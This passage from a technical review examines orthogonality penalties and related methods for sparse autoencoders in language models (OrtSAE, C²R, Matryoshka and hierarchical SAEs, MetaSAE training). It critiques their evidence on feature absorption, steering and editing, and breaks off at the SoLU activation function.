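Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and m takes a few values up to the size of the full dictionary. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is not. The smallest group can then reconstruct the activations for dogs reasonably well only if the "animal" latent fires for them. Since that latent already supplies a, the "dog" latent only has to add d.

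The drawback is that the smallest groups have too few latents to represent all the features in the data. They can reduce their error by merging features that tend to occur together, a problem known as feature hedging.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the methods on several layers of two language models. The table gives the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 70 active latents. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and composition is the share of variation in the decoder directions that a MetaSAE reproduces.

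| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Composition | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.527 | 0.784 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.843 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.836 |

OrtSAE's directions overlap hardly more than random directions, which would have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.10. Compared with BatchTopK, the penalty more than halved absorption and reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. The Matryoshka SAE had about a sixth of OrtSAE's absorption, even though its directions overlapped more, but its reconstructions were worse. On Llama-3-8B, absorption was 0.148 for BatchTopK, 0.070 for OrtSAE and 0.022 for Matryoshka. The three methods ranked in the same order as in the earlier results on both absorption and explained variance.

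The abstract of *OrtSAE* reports reductions of 65% in absorption and 15% in composition. These figures come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version has the same figures.

When Korznikov and colleagues timed training, Matryoshka SAEs took 15% longer than BatchTopK, only slightly longer than OrtSAE with eight chunks, which took 11% longer. They nevertheless write that Matryoshka training takes 50% longer than BatchTopK, and they present needing less compute as another advantage of OrtSAE over Matryoshka SAEs.

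The penalty did not make the latents easier to describe. For each of 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on the texts that activated the latent most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Accuracy was similar for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE.

However, this test detects absorption poorly. Fifty of the 100 texts activated the latent and the other 50 were random. If a latent fires on words starting with E except "elephant", the exception is unlikely to appear among the random texts, so the description "words starting with E" would still score well.

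The difference was also small on two other tests, sparse probing and RAVEL. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a concept such as sentiment. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others.

The exception was spurious correlation removal, a test in which researchers switch off latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict a person's profession. OrtSAE raised the score from 0.308 to 0.322 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and from 0.103 to 0.151 on Llama-3-8B. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher on both models, with 0.385 and 0.191.

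### Circular evidence for atomic latents

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that OrtSAE's latents are more "atomic", meaning that they do not break down into simpler features. They support this with measures of absorption, composition, clustering and the share of unique latents. Clustering is high if latents with similar directions form tight groups. Absorption depends on when the latents fire, but the other three measures use only the decoder directions, which the penalty pushes apart.

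The MetaSAE used to measure composition has 16,384 latents, a quarter of the number of directions it reconstructs. It could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions exactly, even if none of the directions were mixtures. OrtSAE's score of 0.340 is not far above this level. But random directions, which represent no concepts, would also score low. A low score is therefore evidence that the directions have few parts in common, not that each one represents a single concept.

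There is better evidence that some of OrtSAE's latents are simpler. Korznikov and colleagues looked for BatchTopK latents that they could rebuild almost exactly from a few OrtSAE latents. One that fired on the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same word and one for royal titles in general. Another, for "jaw", was a sum of latents for "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". These cases match the dog example, but they are selected illustrations, and the paper does not report how common they are.

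The abstract's claim that OrtSAE discovers 9% more distinct features needs more caution. In the experiment, 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, and 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had one below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that even ordinary SAEs have many latents without a close counterpart in another SAE, so attributing the 9% to the penalty would also require comparing two BatchTopK SAEs with each other. Many of these unmatched latents are interpretable, so a unique latent is not necessarily a mistake.

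Some of the unique latents may also be dead, meaning that they never fire. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE, 4.61% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. A dead latent doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so the penalty can turn its direction away from all the others without increasing reconstruction error.

Jin and colleagues use the average nearest-neighbour cosine as their composition score. This makes the evidence fully circular for OrtSAE, because OrtSAE penalises the average square of nearly the same quantity. A low score confirms that training lowered the penalty, but it is not evidence about the concepts.

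*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* suggests testing whether SAEs of increasing size keep finding the same stable features and add new ones, as they should if atomic features exist. A dictionary can't pass this test merely by spreading out its directions. The paper reports the predicted pattern in SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors.

### Weighting overlap by activity

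OrtSAE penalises an overlap equally whether the two latents fire constantly or almost never. Jin and colleagues' method, called C²R for cross-sample consistency regularisation, weights each overlap by how active the latents are. Its penalty is

(1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where n is the number of latents, j is the nearest neighbour of latent i, and ρᵢ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch. C²R uses OrtSAE's chunks to find the neighbours.

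The norms might help because their sum can be lower for separate latents than for absorption. In a batch with 100 animals, ten of them dogs, separate latents for a and d have norms of √100 and √10, which add up to 13.16. With absorption, the "animal" latent fires 90 times and the "dog" latent fires ten times at strength 1.41, so the norms are √90 and √20 and add up to 13.96. The L1 penalty is instead lower for absorption, at 104 compared with 110 for separate latents. The sum of the norms is lower for separate latents only if fewer than half of the animals are dogs.

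However, 13.16 and 13.96 differ only slightly, while ρ² rises from 0 to 0.5. In this example, C²R therefore works mainly as an orthogonality penalty that is stronger for active latents. The weighting may have a separate benefit, because it keeps the penalty from shifting rare latents before they have learned a useful direction. Only 0.90% of C²R's latents were dead, about a fifth of OrtSAE's share.

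Jin and colleagues trained each kind of SAE five times on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 100 active latents on average. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption.

| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Latents needed per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 |
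| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 |

Another team confirmed that OrtSAE reduces absorption, finding a drop of more than half across repeated runs. The advantage of C²R over OrtSAE is less certain because the two methods' intervals overlap. Jin and colleagues also chose the strength of their own penalty by trying five values on this model.

The methods have nearly the same splitting scores. With 26 letters, a score of 1.04 means that one letter needed one extra latent, and 1.10 means two or three extra latents in total. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods scored exactly the same. First letters may be too easy a test, and the results are weak evidence about whether the penalties prevent a concept like mathematics from splitting.

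The experiments also help to separate overlap from absorption. When Jin and colleagues raised the weight of the C²R penalty from 0.1 to 5, the nearest-neighbour cosine fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and absorption fell from 0.19 to 0.06. This is good evidence that pushing directions apart reduces absorption. But absorption can also be low when directions overlap a lot:

- An ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B had a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.27 but an absorption score of only 0.007.
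- When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, the cosine rose to 0.57, far above BatchTopK's, while absorption fell to 0.026. Reconstruction suffered somewhat.

A dictionary's angles are therefore an unreliable guide to how much absorption it has.

Automated description scores can also mislead, because latents can be easy to describe while the SAE as a whole misses much of what the language model represents. In these experiments, a version of C²R without the factor ρ² had the highest description score, 0.987 compared with 0.924 for the normal version, but by far the worst reconstruction.

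### Orthogonality between encoder and decoder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds hierarchical relations, such as that between "dog" and "animal", into the SAE's architecture. Its hierarchical SAE has a top level of general latents, each with its own small SAE for more specific latents. The small SAE works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when its general latent is active. A "corgi" latent under "dog" can therefore fire only when the "dog" latent is active, so it cannot replace the "dog" latent.

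They also add a bi-orthogonality penalty to the top level. If E is the encoder matrix and D the decoder matrix, the penalty is

‖ED − diag(ED)‖_F / (n² − n)

where diag(ED) keeps only the diagonal. An off-diagonal entry is the inner product between one latent's encoder weights and another latent's decoder direction. If all of these are zero, adding one latent's direction to the activations does not change the reading of any other.

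This condition does not require orthogonal decoder directions. The corrected readouts from the first section satisfy it for two directions with a cosine of 0.3. The condition does not prevent absorption either. For the absorbed dictionary, a and (a + d)/√2, the encoder weights a − d and √2d make every off-diagonal entry zero, so the penalty is zero. Absorption is still complete, because the reading of the "animal" latent is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

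The results fit this analysis. Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoder with and without the penalty on the vectors from which Gemma-2-2B predicts the next token. They looked through the words that activated each latent and found that the penalty did not seem necessary for interpretability or for the hierarchy, but they gave no numbers for this comparison. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead latents, whereas Jin and colleagues found the opposite for OrtSAE.

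The full architecture reduced absorption on the first-letter test and used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. For English and French, the eight most active latents in each language differed by an average of 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. Given the comparison without the penalty, the hierarchy is more likely than the penalty to have caused both improvements.

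Muchane and colleagues also found that the SAE learned meaningful latents from the token vectors only after whitening. Whitening changes the angles between directions, so the effect of an orthogonality penalty on such data depends on which inner product the penalty uses.

### Training against a MetaSAE

Penalties on pairs of directions can miss a latent that combines many features. If a latent's direction is the sum of eight orthogonal feature directions, scaled to length 1, its cosine with each of them is only 0.35. OrtSAE's penalty on this latent would be 0.125, a quarter of the penalty for a mixture of two features, even though a MetaSAE with eight active latents could reconstruct the latent's direction perfectly.

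Levinson therefore trains a MetaSAE alongside the main SAE and penalises directions that it rebuilds easily. If wᵢ is a decoder direction and ŵᵢ is its reconstruction by the MetaSAE, the penalty is

(λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖wᵢ − ŵᵢ‖² / σ²)

Each term is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant σ². Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the MetaSAE frozen, and five steps for the MetaSAE. The main SAE's steps move its directions away from those the MetaSAE can reconstruct, and the MetaSAE's steps then train it to reconstruct the new directions.

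Low composition scores from another MetaSAE would be circular evidence, and Levinson used two other measures. The first was the average absolute correlation between the on/off states of all pairs of latents, which reflects how often they fire together. On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the penalty reduced this average by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. But four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, with little variation, and the reduction compared with them is only about 2%.

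Another flaw of this measure is that a lower average can mean more absorption. Suppose that 1% of tokens are about animals and a tenth of those are about dogs. Separate latents for animals and dogs both fire on every dog token, which gives them a correlation of 0.31. With absorption, the two latents never fire together, and their correlation is −0.003.

The other measure, called fuzzing, is more informative. A language model reads a description of a latent and has to tell a real example of its activity from an altered one. Scores range from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but the improvement was not widespread. When Levinson matched each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE, the new latent scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. The comparison also used only one run of each kind.

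The penalty raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. With a stronger penalty (λ = 1), the error was even higher, and latents fired together more often than they did without the penalty.

Levinson's examples show how hard it is to distinguish better separation of concepts from splitting. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 9B, one latent for "cookies" was replaced by one for baking and two for web browsers. The food and browser meanings are clearly distinct. On GPT-2 large, a latent for the word "let" was replaced by three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. These may be separate features of the model or fragments of one. The original latent had a fuzzing score of 0.64, and the new ones scored 0.65, 0.27 and 0.50, so two of the three were harder to describe.

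### Benchmarks with known features

All of these comparisons are limited because nobody knows which features the language model uses. Scores on standard tests also vary considerably between training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with known features, to avoid both problems.

The benchmark includes the structure that causes absorption. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent are never active together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The remaining correlations between features are weak and random.

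Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They matched each latent with the true feature closest to its direction, then measured how well it detected that feature using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. Matryoshka SAEs had the best score, about 0.88, although they explained less variance than most of the others. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

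The benchmark also exposed a weakness in the Matching Pursuit SAE, which builds orthogonality into its encoding step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this design to keep general features separate from specific ones without forcing the whole dictionary to be orthogonal. The encoder selects the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. The remainder is orthogonal to the direction just removed, so the next latent has to explain something new.

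On SynthSAEBench, this SAE explained the most variance but was poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, it explained even more of the variance, but its latents matched the features less well. The SAE was using chance overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions. On a language model, researchers can measure the reconstruction but not how well the latents match the true features, so they would have taken this change for an improvement.

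None of the five SAEs had an orthogonality penalty. The benchmark should suit OrtSAE and C²R, because a feature's direction is unrelated to its parent's and so almost orthogonal to it, as d is to a in the dog example. If the penalties didn't improve the detection of known features on this benchmark, they probably wouldn't in a language model either. An improvement would be weaker evidence about language models, where related features may have overlapping directions.

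## Effects of orthogonal features on steering and editing

If the directions in a dictionary overlap less, researchers should be able to change one feature without disturbing the others. However, OrtSAE's penalty hardly changed the scores on RAVEL, a test of editing one attribute at a time. OrtSAE is applied to a finished language model, whose later layers never adapt to the new directions. In *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization* (first version February 2026), Miller and colleagues let the model adapt and derived a mathematical link between overlap and the side effects of an intervention.

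### A bound on unwanted effects

The causal argument from the first section rests on what is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. To make it precise, Miller and colleagues compare an ideal model with an actual one. In the ideal model, a matrix A turns the feature strengths z directly into scores for the possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The actual model receives only the activation vector Dz and reads each feature along its own direction, so it works with

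ẑ = DᵀDz

Suppose a researcher adds δ to the strength of feature j. The scores of the two models then differ by

A(DᵀD − I)(z + δeⱼ)

where eⱼ is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. With orthonormal directions, DᵀD = I and the difference is zero. For other dictionaries, Miller and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected squared error in the probabilities. If K of the n features are active at a time, with independent strengths of mean 0 and variance σ², the average error over all choices of j is at most

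½ ‖A‖² (n − 1) q (Kσ² + δ²)

Here q is the mean squared overlap between different directions, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Penalizing the sum of squared overlaps lowers q and therefore the bound.

The proof requires all directions to have length 1, in addition to the assumption about readouts discussed in the first section. The simplified formula also assumes that strengths average zero, but the SAE latents in the experiment are never negative.

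This is an upper bound on errors, so it cannot show that overlap does harm, which would take a lower bound. It is also too loose to be informative at the scale of the experiment. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)q is at least 27.4 for any dictionary. With 20 active features and σ = δ = 1, the bound is at least 288‖A‖². The squared distance between two probability distributions never exceeds 2, so the bound rules out no outcome unless ‖A‖ is below 0.083. A single feature that raises one token's score by 1 per unit of strength makes ‖A‖ at least 1. In this example, 20/21 of the bound comes from interference among features that were active before the intervention.

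Miller and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 12 features in eight dimensions, where the bounds are also not tight. The dictionary with the least overlap has q = 0.071, compared with 0.138 for random directions. It consists of eight orthogonal directions and four more, each in the plane of two of the eight. Two of the extra directions have a cosine of 0.95 with one of the original eight, an overlap that an average over all features would not show. Steering along either of the two would change the reading of that original direction almost as much as its own.

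Similar bounds have been loose in larger systems. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives a bound on the interference between attributes in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many tokens at once. The measured interference was about a tenth of this bound. The derivation assumes that no two attributes share SAE features, but only 20 of the 42 pairs examined met this condition.

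### Unique codes and correct features

A second argument for low overlap concerns identifiability. The guarantee from the section on geometric limits states that an activation vector has only one code with K or fewer active features if K < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the mutual coherence. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two different codes, each with at most K active features, give the same vector. Their difference then combines at most 2K directions into zero.
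2. The Gram matrix of those directions has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries are at most μ in absolute value.
3. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of this matrix lies within (2K − 1)μ of 1. If (2K − 1)μ is less than 1, all the eigenvalues are positive.
4. The directions are then linearly independent, so they cannot combine into zero, which contradicts the first step.

With the 20 active latents that Miller and colleagues allow, the guarantee requires μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two features, to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. This is only slightly above the Welch bound of 0.020, the lowest value that μ could possibly take for a dictionary of this size. Their penalty also acts on the sum of squared overlaps, not on μ.

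The guarantee rules out a second code in the same dictionary, but not a different dictionary that fits the activations equally well. In the earlier example of dogs and other animals, two orthogonal dictionaries rebuilt every input perfectly, but only one had a separate direction for "animal". A unique code is useful for editing because two people who decompose the same activations with the same dictionary will agree on which latents are active, although they may both be using the wrong features.

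### Swapping names in maths problems

Miller and colleagues started with a published SAE that has 65,536 latents and keeps the 20 most active ones on each token. They trained it further on 375,000 maths questions with worked solutions, setting the weight λ of their orthogonality penalty to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 random latents at each step, so any given pair was included about once every 4,096 steps.

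They then froze the SAE's decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model and the SAE's encoder by training small added matrices rather than all the model's weights. The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on a standard maths test.

The intervention test used 12 latents, each representing a male first name, and 30 maths problems, each about a man. Wherever the latent for the original name was active, it was set to zero and the latent for another name was set to 200. A successful swap changes the name in the solution but leaves the arithmetic correct. Trying every ordered pair of different names on every problem gave 3,960 tests.

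The new name appeared in 74.9% of the outputs with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. The first version of the paper reported a similar gap, 70.9% compared with 60.1%. Accuracy was about the same in both settings. The published list of 30 problems gives wrong answers for two of them, including 27 minutes for a wait of 145, which lowers every model's accuracy but should not affect the comparison.

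Miller and colleagues also measured how much else changed. ROUGE-L recall is the share of a reference text's words that reappear in the same order, so higher is better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares which SAE features were active, and lower is better. The researchers repeated the test with five animals (320 swaps) and five places (140 swaps). In the table, the first number in each cell is the result without a penalty, and the second is the result with the strongest penalty.

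| Swapped concept | New concept appears | ROUGE-L recall | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Places | 60.0% → 56.4% | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

In the first row, the large gain is in inserting the new name into the text. The theorem is about leaving everything else unchanged, and the gains there are much smaller. For names, both measures were worse with the two weaker penalties than with none, so they did not improve steadily as overlap fell. The animal results are better evidence for the penalty, since ROUGE-L recall rose at every strength. For places, the penalty did not help insert the new concept. Miller and colleagues point out that solutions often don't need to mention the place.

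A smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B supports the main result. The new name appeared more often as the penalty grew, and the old name remained less often with the two strongest penalties. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the main result, but Miller and colleagues trained only one SAE per penalty on Gemma, and their error bars show variation between test examples, not between training runs.

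The latents did not become easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a description of each latent and then had to pick the matching text out of five. It succeeded between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, with no significant difference between penalties. The descriptions of different latents became slightly less similar. But the SAE with the strongest penalty used about two thirds as many latents as the SAE without a penalty, so some of the change may come from having fewer latents rather than better-separated ones.

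How well the method works may also depend on how narrow the task is. In preliminary tests on Wikipedia text, reported in the first version of the paper, the model's loss stayed comparable but its generated text was often factually wrong. A model trained on the same text without an SAE did not have this problem. Miller and colleagues suspect that such text contains more concepts than the SAE has latents.

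### Column lengths and steering strength

The theorem assumes directions of length 1, but the penalty in the experiment uses raw inner products and does not fix the lengths. Halving the length of every decoder column cuts the penalty to a sixteenth without changing the angles. The SAE can keep the same reconstruction by doubling the latent values, which it is free to do because it limits only the number of active latents, not their size. Some of the drop in the penalty may therefore come from shorter columns, unless the training code reset them to length 1 after each step.

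Shorter columns would also distort the swap test. The vector added to the activations is the latent's value times its column, so a value of 200 would be a weaker push in the penalised model. Results for the animal swaps at other values fit this possibility:

| Value of the new latent | New animal, no penalty | New animal, strongest penalty | Old animal remains, no penalty | Old animal remains, strongest penalty |
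|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 48.7% | 14.7% | 34.4% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 91.2% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The penalised model responded less to small values and was disrupted less by large ones, possibly because the same value produced a weaker push in that model. At the best value for each model, the new animal appeared in 92.2% of outputs without the penalty and 93.8% with it, a smaller gap than at 200. This explanation is less convincing for names, where the penalised model had a similar advantage at 100, 150, 200 and 300. Reporting the column lengths, or comparing pushes of equal length, would show whether it is correct.

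Separated features might also need stronger steering because they have fewer close neighbours. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the steering coefficient that individual SAE features needed to make a language model refuse 10 percentage points more of its prompts. Features with many close neighbours needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between neighbourhood density and the required coefficient was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B at the same layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest correlation for either of the paper's two measures of crowding was −0.27.

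Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering one feature also activates its neighbours, which often promote the same behaviour. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, adding 2w₂ raises the reading of the first feature by 0.6. This is interference if the first feature is unrelated, but it helps if both features lead to refusal. An orthogonality penalty would remove both effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether isolated features cause fewer side effects when steered hard enough to get the same change in behaviour.

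### Effects that add up but are not selective

The name swaps involve one kind of concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one concept changes others of a different kind. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as science or fantasy). They then trained several kinds of SAE, and linear probes for comparison, on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

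The SAEs' DCI scores were high for disentanglement and informativeness but low for completeness. Most latents were therefore specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. Probes restricted to a small number of latents generally stopped improving at about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering might fail to change the intended concept, but did not expect it to change the wrong ones.

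For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they selected the latent most correlated with it and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back the part of the activations that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering. A probe on the last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j caused by steering feature i, the feature's selectivity is

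|Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

where the sum covers only the values of the other three concepts. Independence compares the same intended effect |Δᵢᵢ| with the effects that the features for other concepts have on value i. The table gives average scores when the SAE's training data contained only a weak correlation (0.1) between the science domain and positive sentiment. The shift SAE is a variant that learns from differences between pairs of activations.

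| SAE | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Shift SAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unwanted effects add up to four times the intended one. When the target is a sentiment, for example, that total covers eight values of the other concepts, so the average unwanted effect is half as large as the intended one. A feature that affected every value equally would score 0.125 in that case, so the features were somewhat selective. A few were much better than average, and the highest selectivity for any feature in the table's settings was 1.01, for the TopK SAE on Pythia.

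Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity. When the correlation rose to 0.9, the TopK SAE's selectivity fell to 0.53 on Pythia but rose to 0.67 on Gemma. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by their correlation with the concept, gave larger effects but slightly lower selectivity. The spillover therefore does not come only from steering latents that detect a concept but do not control it. The strength of the intervention may have contributed, because five times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range.

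Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. Adding the two separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They call such features disjoint. Disjoint features aren't necessarily selective. Suppose steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of past tense by 1, while steering another raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both raises them by 2.5 and 4, the features don't interact, but each affects both concepts. Conversely, two features may each change only their own concept when steered alone, but produce an extra effect together if a later neuron fires only when both are present.

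Additive effects are weak evidence that two features occupy separate subspaces, which is how Mueller and colleagues interpret them. If the rest of the network acts like a matrix J, then

J(αw₁ + βw₂) = αJw₁ + βJw₂

for any two directions. Two copies of the same direction would pass the test as easily as two orthogonal ones. The high R² therefore shows mainly that the model and the probe responded almost linearly to these interventions.

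Mueller and colleagues warn that methods which optimise for orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test it directly. None of their SAEs had an orthogonality penalty, and they did not vary the angles between directions while keeping everything else the same. Some of the spillover may therefore come from overlap that a penalty could remove. Running the same four-concept test on the SAEs from the name-swap experiment would help to show whether it does.

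### Separate directions and shared effects

Orthogonal directions can have overlapping effects because the angle between two features is not what determines the side effect of steering one of them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a first-order approximation. If a researcher adds αwᵢ to the activations, a feature j in a later layer changes by about

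α⟨gⱼ, wᵢ⟩

where gⱼ is the gradient of feature j, the direction in which the activations would have to move to increase it fastest. An orthogonality penalty makes wᵢ orthogonal to wⱼ, but it does not act on gⱼ. For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and let the later layers read the first concept with g₁ = (1, 0.5). Adding 2w₂ then raises the first concept by 1, although the two directions are orthogonal.

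Adapting the model to the dictionary, as Miller and colleagues did, lets later layers change how they read its features. But this training only rewards correct next-token predictions. If "past tense" and "passive voice" are often followed by the same word, a layer that reads both features in the same way may predict well, and steering either feature will then affect the model's prediction of that word.

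Normalisation causes a more general side effect, even in a perfectly orthogonal dictionary. Before most computations, a transformer rescales its activation vector to a standard size. If the vector has length 10 and a researcher adds an orthogonal vector of length 5, the new length is 11.2. Rescaling then lowers the reading of every feature orthogonal to the added vector by about 11%. Adding a longer vector lowers these readings further.

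Duan tested whether overlap nevertheless predicts side effects, using 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations and counted how many features of a later SAE changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, features with more crowded neighbourhoods changed more later features (rank correlation 0.47). Duan then used geometric statistics alone to predict which new features would steer cleanly. The table gives the number of later features that changed, divided by the size of the change in the model's output, so lower is better.

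| Model | Predicted clean | Predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.698 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.440 | 0.444 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.267 |

The relationship with geometry was in the expected direction in all four models, but the differences were modest and almost nonexistent in Gemma. The Llama result is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the GPT-2 result is significant only under the more lenient of two corrections. The best single predictor also varied between models. In Llama, the best predictor of how many later features were affected was how strongly a direction acts on the output scores, which is a property of the model's readout, not of the angles in the dictionary. These are correlations among existing features, so they don't show what would happen if training reduced the overlap.

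People who steer several attributes at once have tried to remove the overlap between steering vectors just before steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the activation space so that the steering vectors become orthogonal, then adds them in the transformed space. In one example, the activations along the vectors for coordination and power had a correlation of 0.87 before the transformation. But removing overlap at one layer may not remove it at others. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for a pair of attributes could be nearly orthogonal in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so steering at a different layer changed the interference instead of eliminating it.

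The effect of a feature also varies with the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used SAEs of the same size and at the same layer as in the name-swap experiment. Removing a feature always changes the reconstruction along the same decoder direction, but few features changed the scores in a consistent direction.

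Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of fixed-information features often stayed within a few dimensions, while those of operation features were mostly scattered. This is to be expected, because a feature that helps to copy a word has to promote a different word in each prompt, however the decoder directions are arranged.

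## Reducing feature overlap inside the network itself

Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a trained network leaves the network's own directions unchanged. Miller and colleagues made a model adapt to a nearly orthogonal dictionary, and DecPO penalised similar activations during fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried to get cleaner features by changing the activation function, starting weights, training data or architecture. Few of these methods act directly on the angles between features, and several have been tried only on toy models.

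### Sparsity penalties on neurons

An old way to make neurons specialise is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute activations, to the network's loss. Rotating all the features together changes this penalty but not the angles between the features. A feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it is on a single neuron, and 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two. The penalty is therefore lower when each feature has its own neuron, unless the features often occur together.

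As with DeCov, however, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations, without making any neuron more selective. This may explain a poor result in *Training for Interpretability*, a 2026 essay that compares several methods on a 30-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. The essay measures polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activity is spread across different kinds of context.

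| Change to training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | – |
| L1 penalty | about 22.8 | −5% |
| Decorrelation penalty | about 21.3 | +15% |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself | about 20.3 | −20% |
| Only the top 10% of neurons may fire | 20.5 | −30% |

The decorrelation penalty reduced correlations between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. This fits the earlier examples, where uncorrelated neurons each mix several factors. The limit on active neurons worked best, although about 35% of the neurons never fired on the validation data, and SAEs reconstructed the remaining activity less accurately. In a manual check, 9 of 20 neurons had one clear meaning, compared with 5 of 20 in the unmodified model, but the sample was too small to confirm the improvement.

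### The SoLU activation function

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built competition between neurons into the activation function. If x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, the function is

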